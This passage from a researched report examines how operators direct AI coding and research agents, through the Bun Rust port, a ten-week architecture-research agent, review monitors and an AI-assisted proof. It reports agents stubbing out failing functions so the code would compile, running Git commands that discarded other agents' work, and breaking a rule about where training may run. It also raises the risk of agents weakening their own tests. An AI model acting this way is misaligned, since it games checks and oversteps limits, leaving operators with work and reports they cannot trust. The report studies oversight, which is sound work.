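Asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the performance lost to the incomplete request. The 5–6% pass rates may overstate the harm of not asking, because the tests require the software to start in a particular way and accept particular inputs. An agent that guessed those details wrongly could fail with an otherwise useful program. Even when they asked questions, both models scored more than 25 percentage points lower than when they had everything at the start. Some of the loss came after the client had answered. Across the nine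 models in the main comparison, agents still gave wrong answers on 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

The results also help show which details are worth writing. The complete requirements described in detail what the software had to do but mostly left its internal design to the agent, so the gain they brought is not evidence for the step-by-step scripts that many people write for AI.

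Li and colleagues instructed their agents to clarify important details, so their experiment measures the value of asking but not how readily agents ask unprompted. *CONTRA* (2026) addresses that second question. It compared several methods for deciding what to ask, using four coding agents on ambiguous programming problems with a limit of five questions. Models left to decide for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions. Another method had the model write several versions of a program and ask about differences in their behaviour, but this produced many unnecessary questions. The paper's own method, which tries to keep only questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, struck the best balance for all four agents. Without such a method, an agent's silence is not reliable evidence that the request was clear.

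In everyday use, Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Another 21% were to gather test results or diagnostic information and 12% were to request passwords or other access, which had little to do with the user's intent. The figures suggest that the agent can sometimes recognize when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Features such as Plan Mode may also prompt some of the stops.

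Questions are most useful early, before the agent has built anything on a wrong assumption. Li and colleagues found that, in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter. A round of questions at six in the evening could settle much of what the wholesaler's agent would otherwise have to guess at midnight. But nearly a third came up later, so an operator who can't be reached after the start may still miss something important.

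### When agents wait for people

Every question also takes some of the operator's attention, which can become scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and it identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded with what the paper calls "meta-work", which includes building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of automated tasks.

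Most delays in these sessions occur because an agent is waiting for a person. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news report on the study, puts the share at 80%. It adds that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which leaves less time for answering agents. Anthropic is not a typical workplace, since its staff build the agent they use and get early access to new models. But the change has been fast even there. A year earlier, in August 2025, more than half of the engineers and researchers in Anthropic's survey said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

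It is less clear that the waiting is a problem. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may do very little harm if its task isn't urgent. An operator who hurries through a queue of questions to get every agent moving again may give worse answers, a risk much like approval fatigue.

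## One engineer supervising many agents: the Bun port to Rust

A supervisor can keep agents from queuing for answers by settling most questions before they start. Jarred Sumner did this in May 2026, when he had Claude translate Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He supervised up to about 64 agents at once.

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript software, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic acquired the project in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port. He is therefore describing his employer's product, but Bun's code and tests are public, and outsiders have examined the result.

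Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of recurring memory bugs. Zig makes programmers release memory themselves. If they forget, memory use grows, and if they release memory twice or use it after releasing it, the program can crash. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code with many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no other improvements to Bun in the meantime, so the team would never have attempted it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) agrees that early feedback from a compiler is valuable, but points out that the team could have restructured the Zig code instead, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

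### What Sumner gave the agents

The port was meant to be mechanical. The Rust version should keep the original's features, architecture and performance, and should read as though a program had converted it from Zig. Improvements could wait until after the release. This settled thousands of small design questions in advance and let anyone check a file by comparing it with its Zig counterpart.

The rules came from about three hours of discussion between Sumner and Claude on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote them up as a porting guide, which is 600 lines long according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The guide banned several popular Rust libraries because Bun manages its own files and network connections. It also required agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange the code because of Rust.

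The port needed separate rules for memory, because Rust requires information that Zig code doesn't state, such as how long each piece of data must stay available. Sumner had agents trace how every field in Bun's data structures was used, propose the missing information for each, and submit each proposal to two reviewing agents. The results went into a table so that later agents could look them up instead of each deciding again. The table had 2,253 rows, according to *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an analysis compiled with the help of AI agents. Agents then checked the guide and the table against each other, and Sumner read over the result.

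The trusted evidence was Bun's existing test suite. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they check Bun's behavior regardless of the language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite runs 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. The agents did not write these tests or decide what counted as passing. The suite covers years of decisions about how Bun should behave, many of which nobody would think to put in a prompt.

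### From three files to a million lines

Sumner began with 3 of the 1,448 Zig files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it against the original and the rules, and a fourth applied their corrections. He then extended this procedure to the remaining files using Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which are scripts that hand tasks to many agents in a loop. Over the 11 days he used about 50 workflows, each for one stage of the job.

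At peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. The next stage was to make it compile. After some reorganisation, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which a workflow grouped by component and divided among the 64 agents. Gergely reports that the agents worked on the errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

During those hours, Sumner was out of the loop in Ghanem's sense, but he could still undo anything the agents did. The port was on a separate branch, so Bun's users wouldn't get any of it until he merged it into the main version. According to heise's *AI Porting*, a German news report, he was still telling critics on 5 May that there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely".

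Once the code compiled, the agents got it to print its own version number, then to run a single test file, and then to pass the suite file by file. On the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms. Before merging, he confirmed that the servers were running the tests and not skipping them, and he tried some commands by hand.

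The model use up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Willison (2026) points out, in a post also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, that Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens. The $165,000 leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after the merge, including 11 rounds of automated security review.

### Correcting the process instead of the code

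When the agents produced faulty code, Sumner's policy was to fix the process that generated it rather than repair the code by hand. He spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output for problems. When he found one, he had Claude edit the workflow, then let the agents continue under the new instructions.

The first correction came about two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files. They were sharing one folder and using Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. One agent ran a command that sets aside every uncommitted change in the folder, and another ran the command that restores such changes. An agent then ran a command that returns the folder to its last recorded state and discards everything since. Each command is routine for a programmer working alone, but in a shared folder it also affects the other agents' unfinished files.

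To prevent further conflicts, Sumner had Claude add a rule to the workflow that banned slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and every Git command except those that commit a specific file. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would also have prevented the conflicts, but the copies would have filled the disk. The agents resumed without further conflicts but worked too slowly, so he divided them among four copies of the project, with 16 agents in each.

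The three-file trial had tested the translation rules but not the effects of dozens of agents sharing a folder. Some faults appear only when many agents work at once, so an operator who plans to run 64 agents would do well to try ten first.

A later problem came from a loosely worded goal. When told to get every component to compile, agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. They also began writing long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both practices stopped within a few hours.

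Correcting the process saves more time as the number of files grows. Suppose agents make the same mistake in 5% of the 1,448 files. Repairing those 72 files by hand at ten minutes each takes 12 hours, and the next batch will contain the same mistake. Changing the rule takes a few minutes, and agents can then redo the files. But a wrong rule spreads mistakes just as efficiently, and someone first has to notice that several odd results share a cause. Sumner was well placed to notice because he had written the first version of Bun himself.

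Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, so Sumner used an operating system feature to cap their memory and processor time rather than relying on written rules alone. He called this "stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### Who reviewed the code

Claude did most of the reviewing. At least two agents checked each change, each in a separate context window, so they saw the change but not the implementing agent's reasoning or any other text it had read or produced. They were told to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. Sumner's reason was that an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode for a similar reason.

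The reviewers caught one bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. To close a data channel, Bun hands it to a library, which finishes closing it a moment later, but the Rust code released the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used memory that had already been released, and released it a second time.

A reviewer with a separate context doesn't see the writer's argument, but the two agents are still the same model. The separation therefore probably lowers the covariance between their errors in Ghanem's formula without removing it. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers missed, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Automatic repairs need checking too. According to michaellady, a security review soon after the merge led the team to drop three faulty automatic fixes, one of which would have introduced the kind of memory bug the port was supposed to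 prevent.

No person could have read the whole port before the merge. It added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them at one line per second without a break would take more than 11 days. Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guide and the table, and he read a lot of the code alongside the original Zig. In the analysis, michaellady found no approving review by another person and noted that the team deleted the guide, the table and its lists of known differences from the project just before merging, which makes the work harder to check later.

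The changes to the tests were easier for people to review. According to heise, critics complained that old tests had been altered so that they would pass. Jarred Sumner replied on Hacker News that the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and deleted no test files or existing assertions. One change raised the nesting depth of the data in some tests from 25,000 levels to 200,000. These tests expect Bun to stop with an error when data is nested too deeply, but the Rust version used less memory per level and could read all 25,000 without an error.

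That is a good reason to change a test. But agents that can edit their own tests can also weaken them, so the operator should approve every edit. One reader suggested putting the test changes in a separate pull request, which would have let people inspect fewer than 1,500 lines without searching through a million.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the port had introduced), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion, which checks that some condition holds, runs in every build. The Rust equivalent that the agents used is left out of release builds, along with any code inside it. One such assertion contained the code that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading broke for certain projects in release builds but worked in debug builds,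 which keep the assertion.

Another regression came from a placeholder that was not replaced before the merge. An agent had set a storage size to 64, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real value. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit.

Similar comments appeared throughout the code. *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents worked through 2,327 of them three weeks after the merge. Many were out of date, but about 495 led to a fix or to a check that the agents had postponed, and 101 were left for later. Bun had therefore passed every test while its source code listed hundreds of unfinished jobs. The agents also took the instruction to preserve behaviour literally. In the code that reads font settings, the port keeps a condition from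 the Zig original that, according to a comment, is probably the wrong way round.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley created Zig and is not neutral, but the 19 regressions support the doubt. However, a port does not need a suite that catches every bug. If the tests missed a fault in the Zig version, a faithful translation either copies it, which leaves users no worse off, or turns it into an error that Rust's compiler reports. The danger is that the translation changes behaviour that no test covers.

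The compiler's protection also has gaps. Rust lets programmers mark code as unsafe, which permits operations that the compiler cannot check for memory safety. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that the team could eventually remove about 9,300 of them. In July, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust were still inside unsafe blocks. Many of these blocks were single calls to libraries in other languages.

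Some dangerous code also lacked the "unsafe" label. The blog post *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* describes a function that any ordinary code could call, even though it could return a reference to memory the program had already released. The team marked the function as unsafe and documented how to call it correctly, which was far less work than redesigning the 70 or so places that used it.

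Evidence from real use is more favourable. Prisma, which hosts applications on Bun, reports testing a program that repeatedly read the same file into memory. Under the Zig version, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions and kept growing until the system killed the program. Under the Rust version, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions. Prisma still thinks the translated code needs review, and wants the awkward parts reworked in pieces small enough for a person to follow.

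Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and the first stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August (Willison, 2026). Early users had three months between the merge and the release to find faults that the test suite had missed.

### Ladybird's smaller steps

Three months before the Bun port, Andreas Kling used agents to translate part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to Rust, and directed them much more closely. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) reports that the work took two weeks with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and produced about 25,000 lines. Kling decided what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Ladybird (2026) calls the translation "human-directed rather than autonomous".

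| | Bun | Ladybird |
|---|---|---|
| Rust code | About 1 million lines added | About 25,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days | About two weeks |
| Direction | About 50 workflows, corrected as faults appeared | Hundreds of small prompts |
| Automated review | At least two Claude agents per change | Several passes by different models |
| Main check | Existing test suite | Output identical to the original's, plus existing test suites |

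Kling's check was also stricter. Kling ported the part of Ladybird that turns JavaScript into bytecode, the compact instructions that the browser executes. The old and new versions had to produce identical bytecode, which the project verified across 65,359 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript on the pages.

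A comparison like this reveals any difference on the inputs that someone tries, including differences that a test's author would not have thought to check. It would not have worked for all of Bun, because much of Bun deals with networks, timing and other programs, where two correct runs can differ. But it could have worked for the parts that also turn text into text, such as the one that converts TypeScript into JavaScript. For future ports of this size, michaellady recommends using the old program's behaviour as a reference, as well as the tests.

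The difference in speed is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because Kling used earlier models and chose a relatively self-contained part of the browser. Still, he used hundreds of prompts for 25,000 lines. A million lines would take many thousands at that rate, so one person could not have directed the Bun port this way in 11 days. But an operator who has made hundreds of small decisions about the code can take responsibility for it more easily than one who has read a sample of it. In June, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Kling wrote that the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must be the ones who decide that the changes belong there and "who will answer for the consequences".

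### Work that has no test suite

Few jobs have the advantages these two ports had. In each, the old program already did what the new one should do, so the operator didn't have to describe the intended behaviour in detail. Willison (2026) writes in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that a strong test suite and a trusted program to compare against make such work "much more of a safe bet". Gergely thinks others can repeat the Bun port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget.

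The software developer Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) also quotes, argues that people undersell the port when they dismiss it as easy for this reason. He thinks AI can produce highly complex software for anyone who can "build a verification system and give proper direction". But building that system may be the hardest part of the job, because somebody has to decide what counts as correct for a new product before anyone can test for it.

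The wholesaler's database has no correct copy to compare with, but it does have 500 pairs of records that staff sorted by hand. Suppose the agent classifies all 500 correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect score is

P(no errors) = (1 − *p*)^500

which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.6%. The manager can be fairly confident that the error rate is no higher than that, but in 8,000 merges it would still allow about 48 mistakes. The estimate also assumes that the pairs are a fair sample of the decisions the agent has to make.

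This approach fails if the agent uses the same pairs to improve its work. Bun's agents revised their code until the tests passed, which is reasonable with more than a million checks. With only 500 pairs, an agent that adjusts its matching rules until it gets every pair right may end up with rules that work for few other pairs. The manager could hold back 250 pairs for a final check, but a perfect score on them would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%.

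Other parts of Sumner's method work without a test suite. After the 200-record trial, the manager can ask a separate agent to look for wrong merges without showing it the first agent's reasons, and can change a matching rule instead of correcting merges one by one. These steps should reduce errors, but the manager can't use them to determine when the work is good enough to use. For a legal brief or a business plan, where nobody can prepare a set of correct answers, a person still has to read the result, and running 64 agents would mostly give that person more to read.

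## Redirecting a research agent over ten weeks

Much machine-learning research falls between a software port with a full test suite and a business plan that only a person can judge. Nobody knows the best design in advance, but a test can show which of two designs scores higher. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) put a single agent in charge of such a project for about ten weeks.

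The agent had to design a network that recognises what is in an image. A common type, the vision transformer, divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. The researchers instead allowed comparisons only between channels, the different features the network computes across the image. Most published advice is for networks that compare patches, so the agent couldn't simply follow it.

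The agent was a general-purpose language model working through a command line. It submitted about 150 training jobs, which used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). A typical job took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

### Three documents and a rule for keeping changes

The operators directed the agent mainly through three documents. The research brief stated the question, banned comparing patches, limited the network's size and defined success as accuracy on a fixed set of images kept out of training. It also suggested directions to explore. The workflow template listed the steps of each attempt and prohibited certain actions, such as running two experiments at once. The third document, which the operators added after the first stage, required the agent to cite a published result for each idea or declare the idea its own extrapolation.

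The brief therefore stated the operators' intent, the template held most of the rules, and the accuracy score was the trusted evidence. Each attempt changed one thing. The agent read its log of earlier attempts, proposed a change with reasons, edited the settings or code, submitted the job and ended its turn. When the job finished, a script woke the agent, which kept the change if the new accuracy beat the best so far and otherwise restored the previous version.

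Running one experiment at a time made it easier to tell which change caused each result. It also slowed the project, because about 90% of the ten weeks went to training or waiting for a processor.

### What the operators did during the run

The project had four stages, and the operators decided when each one ended. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions:

| When | What the operators did |
|---|---|
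| Start of the first stage | Issued the brief and the workflow template |
| During the first stage | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| Before the second stage | Gave access to literature, required citations and permitted code changes |
| Before the third stage | Allowed a larger network, chose harder images and told the agent to retune its training settings |
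| During the third stage | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas |
| During the third stage | Required the agent to read its full log each session, and introduced a short summary written by the agent |
| Before the last stage | Required bold structural ideas, asked the agent to assess the novelty of each one, and offered five example directions |
| Start of the last stage | Switched to ImageNet, a much larger collection of images |
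| End of the last stage | Stopped the project |

The list understates the human effort. While the agent was active, the operators also spent one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns. If that continued for all ten weeks, it came to 70 to 140 hours, or roughly half an hour to an hour per job. They also made repairs that are not on the list. For example, when the agent broke a rule against training on the computer that users log in to, they added a script to block such commands.

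According to Safdar and Saadeldin, the agent made all the tactical decisions, such as which idea to test and how to interpret the result. But the operators came close to choosing the ideas themselves by giving it five example directions. The agent had ignored some of these when they appeared in an earlier brief, and preferred to keep working on whatever had succeeded recently. After the operators repeated them alongside a demand for bold ideas, it tried versions of all five.

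### The stall

The agent's first change was to add a standard component to the network. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, from 69.7% to 91.1%, which was about 80% of the agent's total gain on this dataset. By the thirteenth attempt, accuracy had reached 94.1%.

Then progress stalled. Only six of the next 29 attempts succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the total gain came from one change, switching off a technique that blends training images.

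Some of the other gains may have been luck. Training the same network twice usually gives slightly different scores, and the researchers did not repeat every successful run to check. Suppose that 30 designs are equally good and only luck separates their scores. The *k*-th design tested then has a 1 in *k* chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the expected number of apparent improvements after the first design is

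1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30 ≈ 3.0

The agent recorded six wins, so luck could explain up to half of them. The real share is probably smaller, because several changes clearly made the network worse and had little chance of winning by luck. An operator can reduce the problem by having the agent repeat a winning run before building on the result. Repeating all six would have taken about 15 hours at the typical run length.

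The agent kept producing ideas during the stall, but nearly all of them were adjustments to settings, and it did not recognise that such adjustments had stopped helping. An automatic alarm could help, though its threshold would be hard to choose. An alarm triggered by ten failures in a row would have gone off two attempts before the end of the first stage. One triggered by seven would have gone off after attempt 20, just before the largest gain of the stall.

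### What the new direction changed

After attempt 42, the operators gave the agent tools to search papers, code repositories and published models. They also authorised changes to the network's code and revised the brief to ask for ideas based on the literature. The table compares the attempts before and after these changes. The average gain for the first stage excludes the first change, which would dominate the average.

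| | Whole first stage | Stall only | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 42 | 29 | 21 |
| Attempts that changed code | 5% | 7% | 76% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 36% | 21% | 38% |
| Average gain per success | 0.29 points | 0.17 points | 0.19 points |

The success rate barely changed compared with the first stage as a whole, and the average gain fell. Redirecting the agent changed the kinds of ideas it tried much more than it changed their results.

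The comparison with the stall is more favourable because the success rate nearly doubled, but with so few attempts, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in five. The second stage also started from a higher accuracy, where gains are harder to find, and still cut the share of misclassified images from 4.9% to 3.4%. Safdar and Saadeldin believe that the agent would almost certainly have got no further without the new direction. That is plausible, but they did not test it by letting a second copy of the agent continue under the old instructions.

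The run also can't show which of the changes mattered. Permission to edit code would probably lead to more code changes by itself. The researchers credit the wider range of available actions in one passage and the citation rule in another, and they acknowledge that one run can't separate their effects. An operator could test the changes separately by introducing them one at a time. Ten typical attempts after each change would take about 25 hours of training, plus time in the queue.

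Later redirections produced smaller gains. In the last stage, every attempt changed the code and the brief called for bold ideas, but only 12% of attempts succeeded. The two successes raised ImageNet accuracy by a total of 0.26 points. By the same calculation as before, if all the designs were equally good, luck alone would produce two or three successes from that many attempts. One of the bolder ideas lowered accuracy by almost 15 points.

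The operators also had to tell the agent when to doubt its findings. Switching off image blending had gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, so the agent kept it off in the third stage, which used a larger network and 100 categories of image. There, switching a mild form of blending back on gained 0.77 points. The agent retested such findings only because the operators had told it to retune its settings. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

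### How the operators' rule made the agent cautious

Much of the agent's caution came from the rule that it should keep a change only if accuracy improved. Under this rule, the safest proposal is a small adjustment to the current best design. Computer scientists call this method hill-climbing because it resembles walking only uphill. It ends at a design that small changes can't improve, even if a very different design would be more accurate.

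Suppose two changes each lower accuracy by 0.1 points alone but raise it by 0.5 points together. The agent would try each change separately and discard it, and would never test the pair because each attempt could change only one thing. The workflow also allowed only one current design, so the agent could not develop two approaches side by side or go back and build on an older design.

Two observations support blaming the workflow. The share of attempts that changed code jumped when the operators changed the instructions and tools, even though the model stayed the same. The agent also sometimes planned to return to an earlier version if its current path stalled, but the workflow gave it no proper way to do so.

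Other habits seem to come from the model. After a conspicuous failure, the agent made only small adjustments for several attempts, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a small set of well-known papers. Safdar and Saadeldin rate how far the workflow or the model caused each habit, but these are their own judgements. Running the same agent under a different rule would be a better test.

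The agent's notes from the last stage show that its own advice had little effect on what it did. After its final success, it tried five variations on the same component, and all five failed. Partway through, it recognised the problem in its notes and called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", meaning a different kind of calculation within the network, but its next proposal was another variation. It tried something structurally different only on the sixth attempt, which also failed.

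When the agent wrote a note to "pivot", no step in the workflow required it to do so, and the next step again rewarded a small change that might beat the current best. The agent's own aversion to risk may also have discouraged a pivot. An operator who sees such a note can't assume that the agent will act on it.

As in the Bun port, the remedy is to correct the process. The operators could require every tenth attempt to use a mechanism the agent has not tried, even if the agent rates it unlikely to work. They could also let the agent maintain two or three competing designs. Safdar and Saadeldin propose both ideas but have not tested either. The poor results of the last stage suggest that such rules would lead to many failed attempts, so they make most sense when each attempt uses few resources.

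All this evidence comes from one run of one agent on one problem. A second run could have stalled at a different point, because a language model's proposals vary. No human researcher worked on the same problem with the same computing budget, so it is unclear whether a person would have got past the stall sooner.

### Whether a model can choose the next step

People chose every major change of direction in the ten-week project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a test of whether models can make such choices. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March in which its researchers used Claude Code for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it picked a moment when the researcher started a detour before eventually getting back on track.

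Several Claude models saw the work up to that moment and each proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's step. Over 129 such moments, the judge preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. These were Anthropic's best models in November 2025 and April 2026, respectively.

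Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, which gave almost any second opinion an advantage. Another researcher might also have won most of the comparisons, so these figures do not mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

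Overall performance would therefore depend on how often researchers go astray. Let *q* be the share of decisions that are detours, and suppose that a model wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest. Its overall share of wins is

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

which exceeds one-half only when *q* is above about 68%. A researcher who took a detour at two out of three decisions would rarely finish anything.

Also, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to weigh the known result of the researcher's choice against a guess about where the alternative would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and by the same kind of judge.

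The results support using a model as a second opinion when a project seems stuck, but not letting it overrule the operator at every step, because the operator cannot know in advance which decisions will turn out to be detours.

Agents can do more of the steering when people have fixed the goal and the score. Anthropic also describes an April 2026 project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

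The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings, so a failure in one line of work did not have to delay the others. That may have helped them avoid a stall like the one in the ten-week project. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score in the experiment did not guarantee a method that Anthropic could use elsewhere.

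### Models that reopen finished work

A model can also redirect an agent by rejecting its conclusion that the work is finished. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) built a monitor that runs outside the agent. When the agent reaches a decision, the monitor sends a summary of the evidence to a second model acting as judge. The monitor can then leave the agent alone, correct it, or restart it with instructions to continue.

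They tested the monitor on an agent trying to improve a computer model of wildfires. The model predicted too much burning in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering its predictions everywhere would fix the error in those regions but could make the model less accurate in places that do burn, such as the boreal forests of the far north.

In the clearest run, the agent produced two candidates with almost identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The first had lowered the score for boreal regions by 0.086, and the second by only 0.004. The judge rejected the first because of the regional results, and the run accepted the second. The rule from the ten-week project uses only the overall score, so it would have led to the wrong choice. The wholesaler's agent could make a similar mistake if it merged most customers more accurately but did worse on families who share an address.

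In another run, the agent stopped after one shallow search. The monitor restarted it and made it try combinations of ideas it had skipped. The agent found nothing good enough to replace the original wildfire model, so the run ended with the original. The extra search gave stronger support for that conclusion.

Srinivasan and Paragiri had first tried a simpler method, adding a paragraph to the instructions that encouraged the agent to borrow ideas from other fields. The agent combined several mechanisms sooner, but it still stopped after one shallow pass and got no better results. A separate monitor can restart an agent that has stopped, which an instruction given at the start can't do.

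The evidence for the monitor is thin, because only one complete run clearly shows it overruling the highest score. The judge and the agent also used the same model, GPT-5.5, so they may miss some of the same errors. The judge could apply its standard at any hour, but people had set that standard. They decided what information the agent could use and that it must evaluate regions, such as boreal forests, separately.

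*Argus* (2026), the Argus Team's report on its agent system, describes automated redirecting on a larger scale. One agent manages the project, another plans, a third does the work and a fourth reviews it. On 731 software tasks, the reviewer rejected 43 results as incomplete, and 34 of those tasks later passed the official tests. The report doesn't show how many would have passed without further work, so the review may account for fewer than 34 of the passes.

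Argus can also change the working objective. Across six projects to write research papers, it returned to an earlier stage 16 times. One project began as a search for a new method and, after seven returns, became a study of why the methods tried had failed. Such a change could be an honest response to the evidence or an excuse for missing the original target, and the Argus Team acknowledges that the two can look identical from outside. Argus therefore treats the user's underlying intent as fixed, records the evidence for each change of objective and refers some conflicts to the operator. Even a sound study of failures would not meet the needs of an operator who needed a working method.

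### What Carlo Pagano contributed to a proof

People can also redirect agents that are succeeding. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. The class group measures this failure. The proof shows that one part of this group, the 5-torsion subgroup, has an average size of exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields, as Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984.

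Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on an internal version of Gemini 4, produced the proof. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits Cogentic with both the discovery and the later advances, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who also used a second system, Aletheia 2.

新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the collaboration more fully. Cogentic first found a much tighter limit on how fast the average could grow, then proved that the average stays below a fixed bound. Mathematicians had previously been unable to show that any such bound existed. The team then pushed the agents to find the exact value. They proved that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it equals 2.

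Until then, the documented guidance consisted mainly of setting a more ambitious goal after each success. Pagano made his larger contribution afterwards, when he worked through the proof until he understood the idea behind it and turned it into a general method for every odd prime, not just 5. He then gave the method back to the agents to try on other problems.

With it, Cogentic found a new proof of a classic theorem from 1971 and produced the results in a second, 70-page paper. Aletheia 2 used the same approach to improve a bound for the prime 7. Pagano understood the subject well enough to see what the agents had found, so he could redirect them in a way that led to several further results. The operators in the ten-week project, by contrast, were mostly trying to restart progress.

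Cogentic's own procedure also leaves more room for exploration than the keep-or-discard rule did. 新智元 describes a coordinating agent that sends several provers in different directions at once and is not allowed to favour any of them on mathematical grounds. Reviewers assume each step is wrong until someone proves it. If they reject a draft, the system still saves any correct intermediate results and records the dead ends for later rounds. Once the written proofs were final, Cogentic formalised the main theorems in Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

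The published accounts do not record how many instructions Pagano gave or how many hours he spent, so readers cannot tell from them how much human time this kind of guidance takes. DeepMind also did not run the agents without him to see whether they would have found the general method themselves.

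## Supplying trusted information: runbooks, network policies and untrusted text

The agents in the Bun port relied on a test suite, which could not go out of date during the 11 days of work. Agents that support live computer systems rely mostly on documents, which become wrong as the systems change, so their operators have to choose the trusted evidence and also keep it correct.

In IT support, much of that evidence consists of runbooks, written procedures for handling known faults. A runbook for failed data imports might list the log to open, the error to look for and the command that restarts the job. An agent can work through the steps faster than an engineer, but it may not know what the author left out, whereas an engineer can often supply a missing step from experience.

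### How an agent finds a gap in its runbooks

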